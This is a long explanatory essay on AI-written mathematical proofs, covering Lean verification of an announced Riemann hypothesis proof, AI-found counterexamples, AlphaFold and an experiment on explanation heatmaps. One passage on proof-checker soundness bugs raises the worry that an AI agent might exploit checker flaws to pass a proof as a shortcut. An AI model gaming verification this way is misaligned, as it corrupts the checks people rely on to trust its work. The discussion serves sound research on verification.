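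Sometimes the mismatch is easy to spot on inspection. OpenAI released several hundred AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed that it did.

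### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks on the day of the release with the help of an AI coding agent. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules (Lean files) compiled without an error. The main obstacle to compiling is computing power. When Anthropic had earlier asked the Xena blogger to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores. By 21 November, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's library.

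Compiling is weak evidence by itself that a proof is correct. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked. It exploited a flaw in how Lean cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's proof. Nobody has suggested that Alpöge's proof exploits the flaw, but compiling it in that version could not establish that it was correct.

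An author can also redefine a symbol so that a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" means something trivial, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. To rule this out, Lean users wrote a "challenge" file that contains the statements without proofs and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this file with what Alpöge's code proves, and both found that the theorem's statement was exactly Mathlib's. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which showed that nobody had altered the underlying definitions.

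The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to assume only Lean's three standard axioms, and Sutherland's audit found only those. Roughly, they allow a mathematician to treat equivalent statements as equal, to choose an element from any nonempty collection, and to treat related objects as equal after grouping them together. If Alpöge and Claude had used Lean's usual placeholder to leave a gap in the argument, the audit would have shown an extra axiom.

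### Bugs in the proof checkers

To check validity, Sutherland exported the proof to a single file of about 62 gigabytes. The file contains only the raw logical steps, so a checker can go through them without running any of the author's code. The checker nanoda accepted the file in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes using 64 processor threads. A third, lean4lean, checked the compiled modules instead and accepted all of them, although five needed a higher step limit. Lean's own kernel had also accepted every module separately, and by the next day it had accepted the exported proof too.

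Until 2026 this might have looked excessive. Carneiro (2024) noted in *Lean4Lean* that nobody had reported a soundness bug (one that lets a false proof through) in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. Then AI models became good at finding bugs. On 22 July 2026 the Lean developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a bug report, according to their account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

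The tool for matching statements did not protect against this second bug. Nanoda did not have the bug. The usual argument for running several checkers is that programs written by different people are unlikely to contain the same mistake. But nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both, as the Lean release notes acknowledge. Agreement between checkers is therefore strong evidence against an accidental error, but weaker evidence against a deliberate exploit by an opponent who has studied them all. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, had not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being told to. The worry was that an agent under pressure to produce a very long proof might cheat because it was less work.

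In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes two attempts at a more reliable proof checker. The first, in July, was a program that justified every step it took in a simpler system based on set theory. It handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. He later created con-leche, which has a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran con-leche and another verified checker, con-ron, on the Riemann proof. This addressed both errors in the programs and the deeper concern that Lean's logic might contain a flaw.

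Somebody still has to read the theorem about con-leche and decide whether it states what a user needs. This is again the problem of reading a formal statement, though it is much smaller and the result is more reusable.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. It could also fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis if every expert had misread Mathlib's definition. Both possibilities are remote, and the hypothesis now counts as a theorem.

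### What people could explain by early December

On the day of the release, Quanta Magazine reported that nobody yet understood the many steps of the proof. Several mathematicians immediately began to map it, mostly with the help of AI systems. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online atlas, divides the argument into fourteen components and links them to the Lean code. It presents the proof as one hard estimate followed by two fairly standard transformations.

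The estimate is an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, which measure how far the primes depart from their expected distribution. There are long ranges of x, arbitrarily far out, in which these sums never rise much above the square root of x.

The next step uses the bound to limit where zeros can lie. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to such a sum, and the wave's height grows like x^σ, where σ is the zero's real part. At x = 10^10, a zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave about 10^7 high, ignoring constant factors, while the square root of x is 10^5. The wave would be a hundred times too high, and the excess would keep growing. Because a wave goes up as well as down, an upper bound over a long enough range is enough to rule it out. Therefore, no zero can have a real part greater than 1/2.

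The last step uses a symmetry of the zeta function's zeros. Apart from the negative even numbers, whenever s is a zero, so is 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.3 would therefore require another with real part 0.7, which the previous step ruled out. The same argument applies to any real part below 1/2, so all the remaining zeros must have real part exactly 1/2.

Someone who has followed this can explain what would go wrong if the hypothesis were false, which they couldn't learn from a checker's verdict alone. The atlas also presents these later steps as a separate Lean result that explicitly assumes the estimate. Two kernels accepted the step from bounds on the prime sums to the Riemann hypothesis.

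The difficulty is in the estimate. The atlas lists the estimate's ingredients, including chains of about √x "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another, and bounds from a branch of number theory called Iwasawa theory. It shows where each ingredient occurs in the code, but only some had also passed an individual check. The list helps a specialist start reading, but it is not enough by itself to derive the bound or to predict where the same method would fail.

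Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, got further into the estimate and ran into the same difficulty. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide that aims to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 pages the next day. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so the inequality itself remains unproved in the guide.

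For Avigad, understanding a proof includes being able to justify its inferences. By that standard, a careful reader of the guide could claim to understand how the theorem follows from the thirteen hypotheses, but would still have to rely on Lean for the hypotheses themselves. This is real progress for two days' work, and it makes the remaining task much more definite, since a specialist can now pick one hypothesis and try to prove it.

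Most of the proof's length was avoidable. A volunteer project called rh-trim first tried to delete code that the final theorem did not use. Jay reports that this could save at most about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the tools it needed, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Shortening the proof substantially therefore required somebody to reorganise the mathematics.

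On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. An ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Rubinstein checked that the five theorems were unchanged, and all six kernels he ran accepted the proof.

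Jay estimates that 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of readable mathematics, but this estimate relies on the figure of 250,000 pages. The corrected figure of 60,000 pages gives about 310 by the same method, and even that is only a guess, because compact code fits more mathematics into each line. Sernau also released a longer edition, which he evidently expected people to read instead of the compact one. It has extensive documentation and guides for navigation, and is about four times as long.

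Whether the proof contains a new idea is still unclear. Terence Tao had suggested in March that solving the problem would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, argues that no new kind of mathematics has appeared so far, and compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the chess computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated his map of the proof. Such maps can be rough. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, another online map, a classifier assigns each module to a field of mathematics, but its labels match a language model's reading only about half the time. It seems safer to accept Williams's judgement on 24 November that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it contained such insights.

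Experts had at least begun to explain the proof to one another. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that proof by Lean code bypasses understanding. The proof is valid if the symbols follow the rules, but he said the real object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". He also found "nonsensical statements" in Alpöge's four-page note.

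The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement does not contradict Radziwill. In it, they certify that the theorem is correctly stated and proved, and they look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas. Radziwill's complaint was fair on 20 November, when only the code and the note were available. The atlas and Rubinstein's guide have since answered part of his question by showing why the estimate implies the theorem. He would presumably still ask why the estimate holds.

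In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make a stronger claim, that Alpöge's derivation lacks something a proof must have. They argue that proofs have a special status because they give people reasons to believe a theorem that do not depend on anyone's testimony. A reader can, in principle, check the argument for themselves. In their view, a proof can play this role only if it is intelligible and mathematicians can share its ideas. Formal proofs have long served as the ideal because software can check them even if they are unintelligible. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formal proofs is a reason to look for a different ideal.

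One reply is that a person can check Alpöge's proof without relying on testimony from Alpöge, Anthropic or Sutherland. Sutherland has published the exported file with instructions, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on it in under four minutes. They still have to trust the program and the machine, which was Tymoczko's objection to the four colour proof in 1979. But readers of ordinary proofs have to trust people. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians borrow tools from fields they have not mastered, and that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes.

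Their view also implies, awkwardly, that if a derivation has to be intelligible to be a proof, Alpöge's code has been turning into a proof since 20 November, as people have written guides to it, although nobody has changed the code. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this, since they say that mathematicians build trust in proofs gradually and in public. It seems simpler to say that the code was a proof from the start and that people are coming to understand it. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the certificate alone does not give mathematicians ideas to share. But "empty" is too strong, because mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about what follows if the hypothesis is true, and they can now use those results unconditionally.

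A rival manuscript has the opposite strengths. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. The generalised hypothesis also covers relatives of the zeta function. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, wrote that the work was entirely human and looking good so far. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reviewing it for months, and the plan had been to spend a year polishing it before any announcement.

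Masullo wrote his argument for mathematicians to read, so it has the form that De Toffoli and Duede ask for, but nobody yet knows whether it is correct. An earlier attempt of his failed, and many number theorists are withholding judgement. On 23 November, Number 10 reported Conrad as saying that the manuscript was "undergoing major revision" and that experts could not judge the method until the revision was finished. Vakil asked readers to check the draft and to formalise it, and Lean users have started to discuss what formalising it would involve.

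## What do mathematics and science lose when results are verified but not understood?

Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, although hardly anyone can explain the central estimate in its proof. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, sets out how much work is left at that point. The essay divides the solving of a problem into five stages:

1. Generation: a person or an AI system produces a proof.
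2. Verification: somebody, or a proof assistant, establishes that it is correct.
3. Exposition: somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Digestion: other mathematicians accept the result, absorb its ideas and use them in their own work.
5. Canonicalisation: the result enters the textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao regards canonicalisation as the slowest and most valuable stage. AI systems also depend on it, because they learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries reworking.

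Until recently, a mathematician who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique that other people learned, taught and applied elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair proxy for progress on many of mathematicians' other goals. Tao expects these goals to diverge because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. AI companies gain publicity from solved problems, and their systems can solve them without training a student or giving anybody a new technique.

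Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes a small example. Sidharth Hariharan, Maryna Viazovska and several colleagues were translating Viazovska's prize-winning proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions into Lean, and had planned to make part of the work an undergraduate's thesis. Then Gauss, an AI system built by the start-up Math, Inc., produced the whole formal proof. This verified the result sooner, but the team lost a project they had also intended as a way to learn.

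Tao takes his standard of progress from William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston wrote that mathematicians should judge their work by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". By this standard, a proof that nobody can follow has some value, because knowing that a statement is true can save people from trying to refute it, but most of its value will come only if people understand it.

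### Backlogs between the stages

Tao predicts a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". He expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than people can write them up, and readable papers faster than volunteer referees can handle them. He also expects more published results than mathematicians can work into a definitive form.

Signs of this appeared within weeks of the essay. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It consisted of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd wrote soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it. A month after the announcement, OpenAI released its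 batch of AI-written papers. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) reports that the batch contained more than 700 manuscripts on 372 families of problems, at various stages of verification.

The verification backlog may turn out to be the mildest, because AI systems can also write formal proofs. In August, Alpöge used Claude to answer a 1947 question about the six-dimensional sphere. His paper was nearly 100 pages long, and he agreed that it was badly written. Quanta Magazine reported a few weeks later that Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had already formally proved a version of the result. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid said that the work of understanding Alpöge's argument and connecting it with the formal proof had "just begun".

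Some AI proofs take little work to understand. In the spring of 2026, Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a Paul Erdős problem that had been open for 60 years and received a correct proof less than a page long. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes the mathematician Jared Lichtman, who thought the proof elegant enough for "The Book" in which Erdős imagined God keeping the perfect proofs. AI assistance doesn't necessarily make a long proof obscure either. Gamburd notes that when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI on a related problem about fluids, Buckmaster could explain the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour call.

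One reason results can be verified but not understood may be what developers train their AI systems to do. Klowden and Tao (2026) warn in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that a system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little sense of why the argument works or where else it might apply.

### The unit distance conjecture

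In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. Since 65 equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid by that factor makes these distances 1. Using 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, gives 32 neighbours instead of 16. But the number of neighbours grows very slowly with the size of the grid, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He proposed that for any ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

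On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof, which the nine mathematicians had checked and partly generalised. According to *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 2026), mathematicians had received the AI's argument before the announcement, so work on understanding it had already begun.

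The points of Erdős's grid are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole. Erdős kept this number system and brought in more and more primes. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and moves to larger and larger number systems, in which each prime splits into more and more factors. Suppose that a system of size f gives about A^f points, each with about B^f neighbours at distance 1, and that A and B are greater than 1 and stay the same as f grows. Then n points have roughly this many pairs:

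```
n × B^f  =  n^(1 + log B / log A),   where n = A^f
```

If A were 100 and B were 2, the exponent would be about 1.15 for arrangements of any size. Erdős's conjecture rules out an exponent that stays a fixed amount above 1 as the arrangement grows. The hard part is finding number systems that keep A and B within suitable bounds, and a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s provides them.

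The nine mathematicians' version is simpler than the AI's, which used many primes and carefully balanced their number against the other quantities. After reading the AI's proof, Will Sawin realised that a single prime was enough. The mathematicians' version raises the exponent above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Sawin soon found a construction that raises it by 0.014114, as Senger noted on 27 May in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). The best known upper bound allows an increase of up to 1/3. By June others were improving the numbers further, as in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

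Specialists understood the proof about five weeks before software had checked all of it. The company Logical Intelligence had a Lean version within a week, but it assumed the deep theorem from number theory. On 26 June, Alexeev announced a version that assumed nothing beyond the axioms. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* puts its length at 1.2 million lines, which an OpenAI model took three weeks to write. Tao's stages can therefore happen out of order, and a few readable pages can give mathematicians confidence in a proof sooner than formal verification does.

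Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people had suspected, but it introduced no new geometric tools.

Sawin explained why experts had missed the construction. Carrying out Erdős's method in any other fixed number system gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Sawin also found serious obstacles to extending the new method to two related problems: counting the different distances among points in a plane and counting unit distances in three dimensions. Knowing where a method is likely to fail is part of comprehension, and no certificate would have provided that knowledge.

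### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and use polynomials to compute the same number of new ones. It states that if such a map can be undone near every point, then a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere. Claude Fable 5 was working on the problem on 19 July 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, and Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables on 20 July. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry also dated 20 July, checks the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle.

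Hardly anyone needed the software, because a reader can confirm by hand that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), and a short calculation shows that the map can be undone near every point. But the calculation seems miraculous, because it works only if 1,329 coefficients cancel, far more than a map of this kind has free coefficients to adjust. Readers can therefore follow a very short proof and still not understand why it works.

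On 21 July Tao posted an explanation on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Other mathematicians had already found a geometric account, and Tao rewrote it with as little algebraic geometry and as few miracles as he could. The idea begins with ordinary multiplication. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one is a cubic, and the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can arise in three ways:

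```
(x − 1) × (x² − 5x + 6)
(x − 2) × (x² − 4x + 3)
(x − 3) × (x² − 3x + 2)
```

The multiplication cannot be undone globally, because the cubic alone doesn't determine which pair of factors it came from, but it can be undone near a particular pair. For example, if the linear factor was x − 1 and the cubic changes slightly so that its roots move to 1.01, 2.02 and 2.99, the root 1.01 must belong to the new linear factor, because the other two are too far away.

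A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, and a cubic has four. Tao imposes conditions that reduce the inputs and the outputs to three dimensions each. He then has to show that the restricted inputs are equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which is true in only one of three essentially different cases. Tao verifies this with a calculation but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation", so even he doesn't fully understand this step.

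The explanation took about a day and gave mathematicians a recipe whose parts they can vary separately. They learned much less about how the AI had found the map. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reported that neither Alpöge's prompts nor the model's output was public at the time.

### Can digestion keep up?

These two cases are encouraging, but they were probably easy ones, because both results are counterexamples with arguments that fit in a few pages. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, at first misheard the news about unit distances and thought the AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could more easily imagine a machine finding without a major new idea. Victor Wang, another of the nine, suspected that people would have been less willing to check the details if the argument had been somewhat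 longer.

The digestion also took a lot of expert attention. If each of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's October release needed nine specialists, there would be more than 3,300 places to fill. Most of those problems are presumably less interesting than Erdős's, so many of the places would stay empty.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, doubts that digestion is an adequate substitute. He argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, and that people who only digest machine proofs become messengers. He cites Tao's post on the Jacobian conjecture as an example, calling it a report of AI-generated thoughts. This goes further than Tao's own disclosure that he discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

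Weinreich's point about writing is plausible, though he supports it mainly by appealing to his readers' experience. It doesn't apply to all digestion, because the nine mathematicians rewrote the unit distance proof for themselves and ended up with a simpler argument. It is a much stronger objection to someone who reads an AI system's summary.

### An audit of OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten further results, all with Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reviews of these results, at least one per result. No confirmed error in a main result had survived, but the reviewers had checked some arguments much more deeply than others.

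| Result | What reviewers did | What they accepted or left open |
|---|---|---|
| How good a standard method for bounding sphere packings can be in high dimensions | recalculated the central constant | did not rederive all the estimates |
| Hardness of finding the nearest point in a lattice | reconstructed the argument and followed its exponents | some calculations remain abbreviated |
| A counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture | judged the main construction sound | only one review exists |
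| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | found no error | could not fully check several compressed steps |

Sienicki and Sienicki warn in their audit that these reviews do not amount to independent human reproductions of all ten proofs. They also disclose that they contributed to the reviews, so their audit is not independent either. In one case, the reviewers mistakenly reported an error in a proof about quantum games. They withdrew the objection when they found that software had dropped a bar from above a symbol while extracting the text. The missing bar had turned a probability of failure into a probability of success.

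Later papers that build on a result are another kind of evidence that people understand it. One of the ten results constructs a group that is not "sofic", meaning roughly that finite permutations cannot approximate it. Within weeks, Fournier-Facio had used the same technical criterion to build further examples, as had Kun and Thom. Adapting a construction usually requires knowing which of its parts are essential, so this is better evidence of comprehension than a favourable review. It is weaker evidence than it used to be, because someone who writes a follow-up paper with AI help may not understand the original. Follow-up papers on two of the other results disclose substantial help from AI models.

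### Predicting how proteins fold

Outside mathematics, researchers usually test a prediction by experiment, and a prediction can be accurate without explaining anything. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them, and its public database now holds more than 200 million predictions. Biologists use these to interpret blurry experimental data, look for places where a drug might bind and decide which experiments to run. They can do this without knowing how the model reached its answer, because each prediction comes with a confidence score and a laboratory can test the ones that matter most.

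In a 2008 review, Ken Dill and colleagues split the protein folding problem into three questions. The first is whether a computer can predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which AlphaFold largely answers for proteins that have a single stable shape. The other two are what balance of forces gives a sequence its particular shape, and how the chain folds so quickly. In the 1960s Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying ten trillion of them every second would take about 10²⁷ years, but many proteins fold in less than a second.

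AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. A researcher who wants to stop a protein from misfolding may need to know how it folds. Understanding why the predictions succeed also helps, because otherwise researchers have to find out by trial and error where the predictions fail. They are known to be less reliable for proteins with several shapes or no fixed shape.

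### Illusions of understanding

Researchers may not notice the gaps in their understanding. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett described three illusions that AI tools could encourage among scientists. Researchers with an illusion of explanatory depth believe they understand something better than they do. Those with an illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only the ones AI tools can test. Those with an illusion of objectivity believe that a tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

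AlphaFold could cause all three. A biologist might look at a predicted shape and feel that it explains how the protein folds. A laboratory might drop its work on shape-changing proteins because the tool handles stable ones better. Its members might also forget that AlphaFold was trained on the structures earlier researchers had managed to determine, which are not a random sample of proteins.

Messeri and Crockett present an argument and a warning about these illusions, but they do not measure how often scientists fall into them. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest one way it could happen. A researcher could use an unchecked AI suggestion as the premise of a second claim and then of an experiment, until they know the line of reasoning so well that they mistake familiarity for understanding.

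### What testimony and opaque models can provide

Scientists relied on results they did not understand long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. If knowing something required personally having all the evidence for it, perhaps nobody would know what the paper reported. Hardwig concluded that a person can rationally believe a claim because others have good reasons for it, even without having those reasons.

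Hardwig's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that scientists should believe only what they personally understand, but it is less reassuring about AI. In his example, somebody understood each part of the experiment, and a doubtful colleague could ask them about it. Perhaps nobody can answer a similar question about AlphaFold's internal calculations, or about an obscure file in the original Riemann proof. The argument can justify believing such results, but it gives no reason to stop trying to explain them.

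Opaque models can also contribute to understanding directly. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that understanding is limited less by a model's complexity than by a lack of evidence linking the model to the thing it represents. Doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to whether it is cancerous, so a model that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if they cannot follow its calculations. Sullivan contrasts this with a model said to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Without independent evidence of a connection between the two, the model's accuracy does not show what its predictions are based on.

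Sullivan's argument seems right, and it helps to separate what AlphaFold can explain from what it cannot. Experiments since the 1960s have shown that a protein's sequence is often enough to determine its shape, and laboratories have confirmed many individual predictions. A predicted shape can therefore help explain why an enzyme binds one molecule and not another. The evidence linking the model's internal steps to the movements of a real protein chain is much weaker, so the model explains little about how proteins fold.

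### When is a certificate enough?

Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, once spent a week on a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck asked, in effect, whether the same holds for group schemes, a generalisation that matters in algebraic geometry. On 11 July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page counterexample that an AI model had found. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which another AI model produced within four hours. He took less than five minutes to check that the statement used only Mathlib's definitions and matched the intended claim, and that the proof compiled.

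For many purposes, knowing the answer is enough. A mathematician who learns that a statement is false can stop looking for a proof, and one who learns that a theorem is true can apply it exactly as it stands. A cryptographer who needs a bound on the primes can take it from the Riemann hypothesis without knowing about theta lifts. Such users still have to understand the statement and confirm that its conditions hold in their own case, but they don't need to understand the proof.

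Going beyond a verified result requires understanding it. Sawin could not have simplified the unit distance proof, strengthened it or identified the obstacles to extending it if he had known only that the conjecture was false. Repairing a proof also requires understanding. Klowden and Tao point out that one wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but that mathematicians who know the proof's strategy can often fix a local error. Teachers need to understand a result to explain it, and researchers need that understanding to choose a promising next problem. In the natural sciences, a tested prediction may be enough for cases like those tested, but relying on it in unfamiliar conditions is much safer for someone who knows why it works.

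Not everyone who uses a result has to understand it, provided that some people do. To ensure this, Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete", even if software has verified it. This rule is sensible for journals, because it makes authors do some of the work of understanding a result before they ask for referees' time. It would be too strict if it applied to releasing results in any form, since Buzzard could use the Grothendieck counterexample within minutes of receiving the code. Public registries of formal proofs, one of which Tao lists among new projects, could hold results that people can already use but cannot yet explain.

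## Do correct explanations help people understand an AI and judge when to rely on it?

People can safely use a verified theorem without understanding its proof, because the theorem has no exceptions. AI systems that assess loans or check facts do make mistakes, so the people responsible for them need to know roughly what a system will do and when to overrule it. Explanations should help with both. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on methods for explaining AI decisions, and they often judge a method by how faithful its explanations are to what drove the decisions. They much less often test whether more faithful explanations help people understand an AI better.

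### Predicting an AI's decisions from a heatmap

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 participants, controlling exactly how correct the explanations were. Each participant saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into Class A and Class B. In one short stretch, every Class A curve had an added peak and every Class B curve had an added dip. Nobody told the participants this rule, and they would have struggled to spot it unaided because random movements elsewhere in the curves produced peaks and dips of a similar size. They had to rely on a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marked the part of the curve behind the AI's decision.

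Each curve had 200 points, and the decisive stretch covered 30 of them. For one group of participants, the researchers placed the heatmap over the decisive stretch. For the other three groups, they shifted it sideways so that it overlapped that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. At 70%, the heatmap still covered 21 of the 30 decisive points.

Participants made 20 practice predictions and learned after each one how the AI had classified the curve. They then made 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would get about half the answers right. Predicting an AI's output, called forward simulation, is one of several tests of comprehension. After the test, the researchers asked participants what pattern they thought the AI used.

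| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Average test score | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Scores were clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues take this to suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which a heatmap stops being useful. They cannot say where it lies, because their data on the step from 100% to 85% are compatible with anything from no fall to a fall of almost 15 points. The similar scores at 70% and 55% are weaker evidence for a threshold than they appear, because people who are already close to guessing cannot do much worse.

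The averages don't show how much participants differed. Of the 51 who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which would happen about once in 170 attempts by guessing. Many of the others stayed near 50%. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. So less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

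More than half of the participants with fully correct heatmaps therefore did not reach that mark. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a dip the other. Some may never have considered the curve itself: when asked about the AI's pattern, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighting, not the data underneath.

Some people also predicted well without correctly naming the AI's rule. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Wrong answers included the curve's overall trend and how much it varied. On Avigad's account of understanding as a set of abilities, these participants had the ability to predict but lacked the ability to state the rule. They may have learned to read the heatmap without learning the rule, or they may have known the rule but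 struggled to describe an abstract curve in words. A single written question cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

This experiment simulated the AI with a rule far simpler than any a real model is likely to use, so people might do worse with real systems. Because every group had a heatmap, the results do not show whether a partly wrong heatmap is worse than none. The simulated AI was also always right, so a correct account of its decisions was also a correct account of the task. A real model can rely on a bad rule, and a faithful explanation will then describe that bad rule.

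### Heatmaps for photographs

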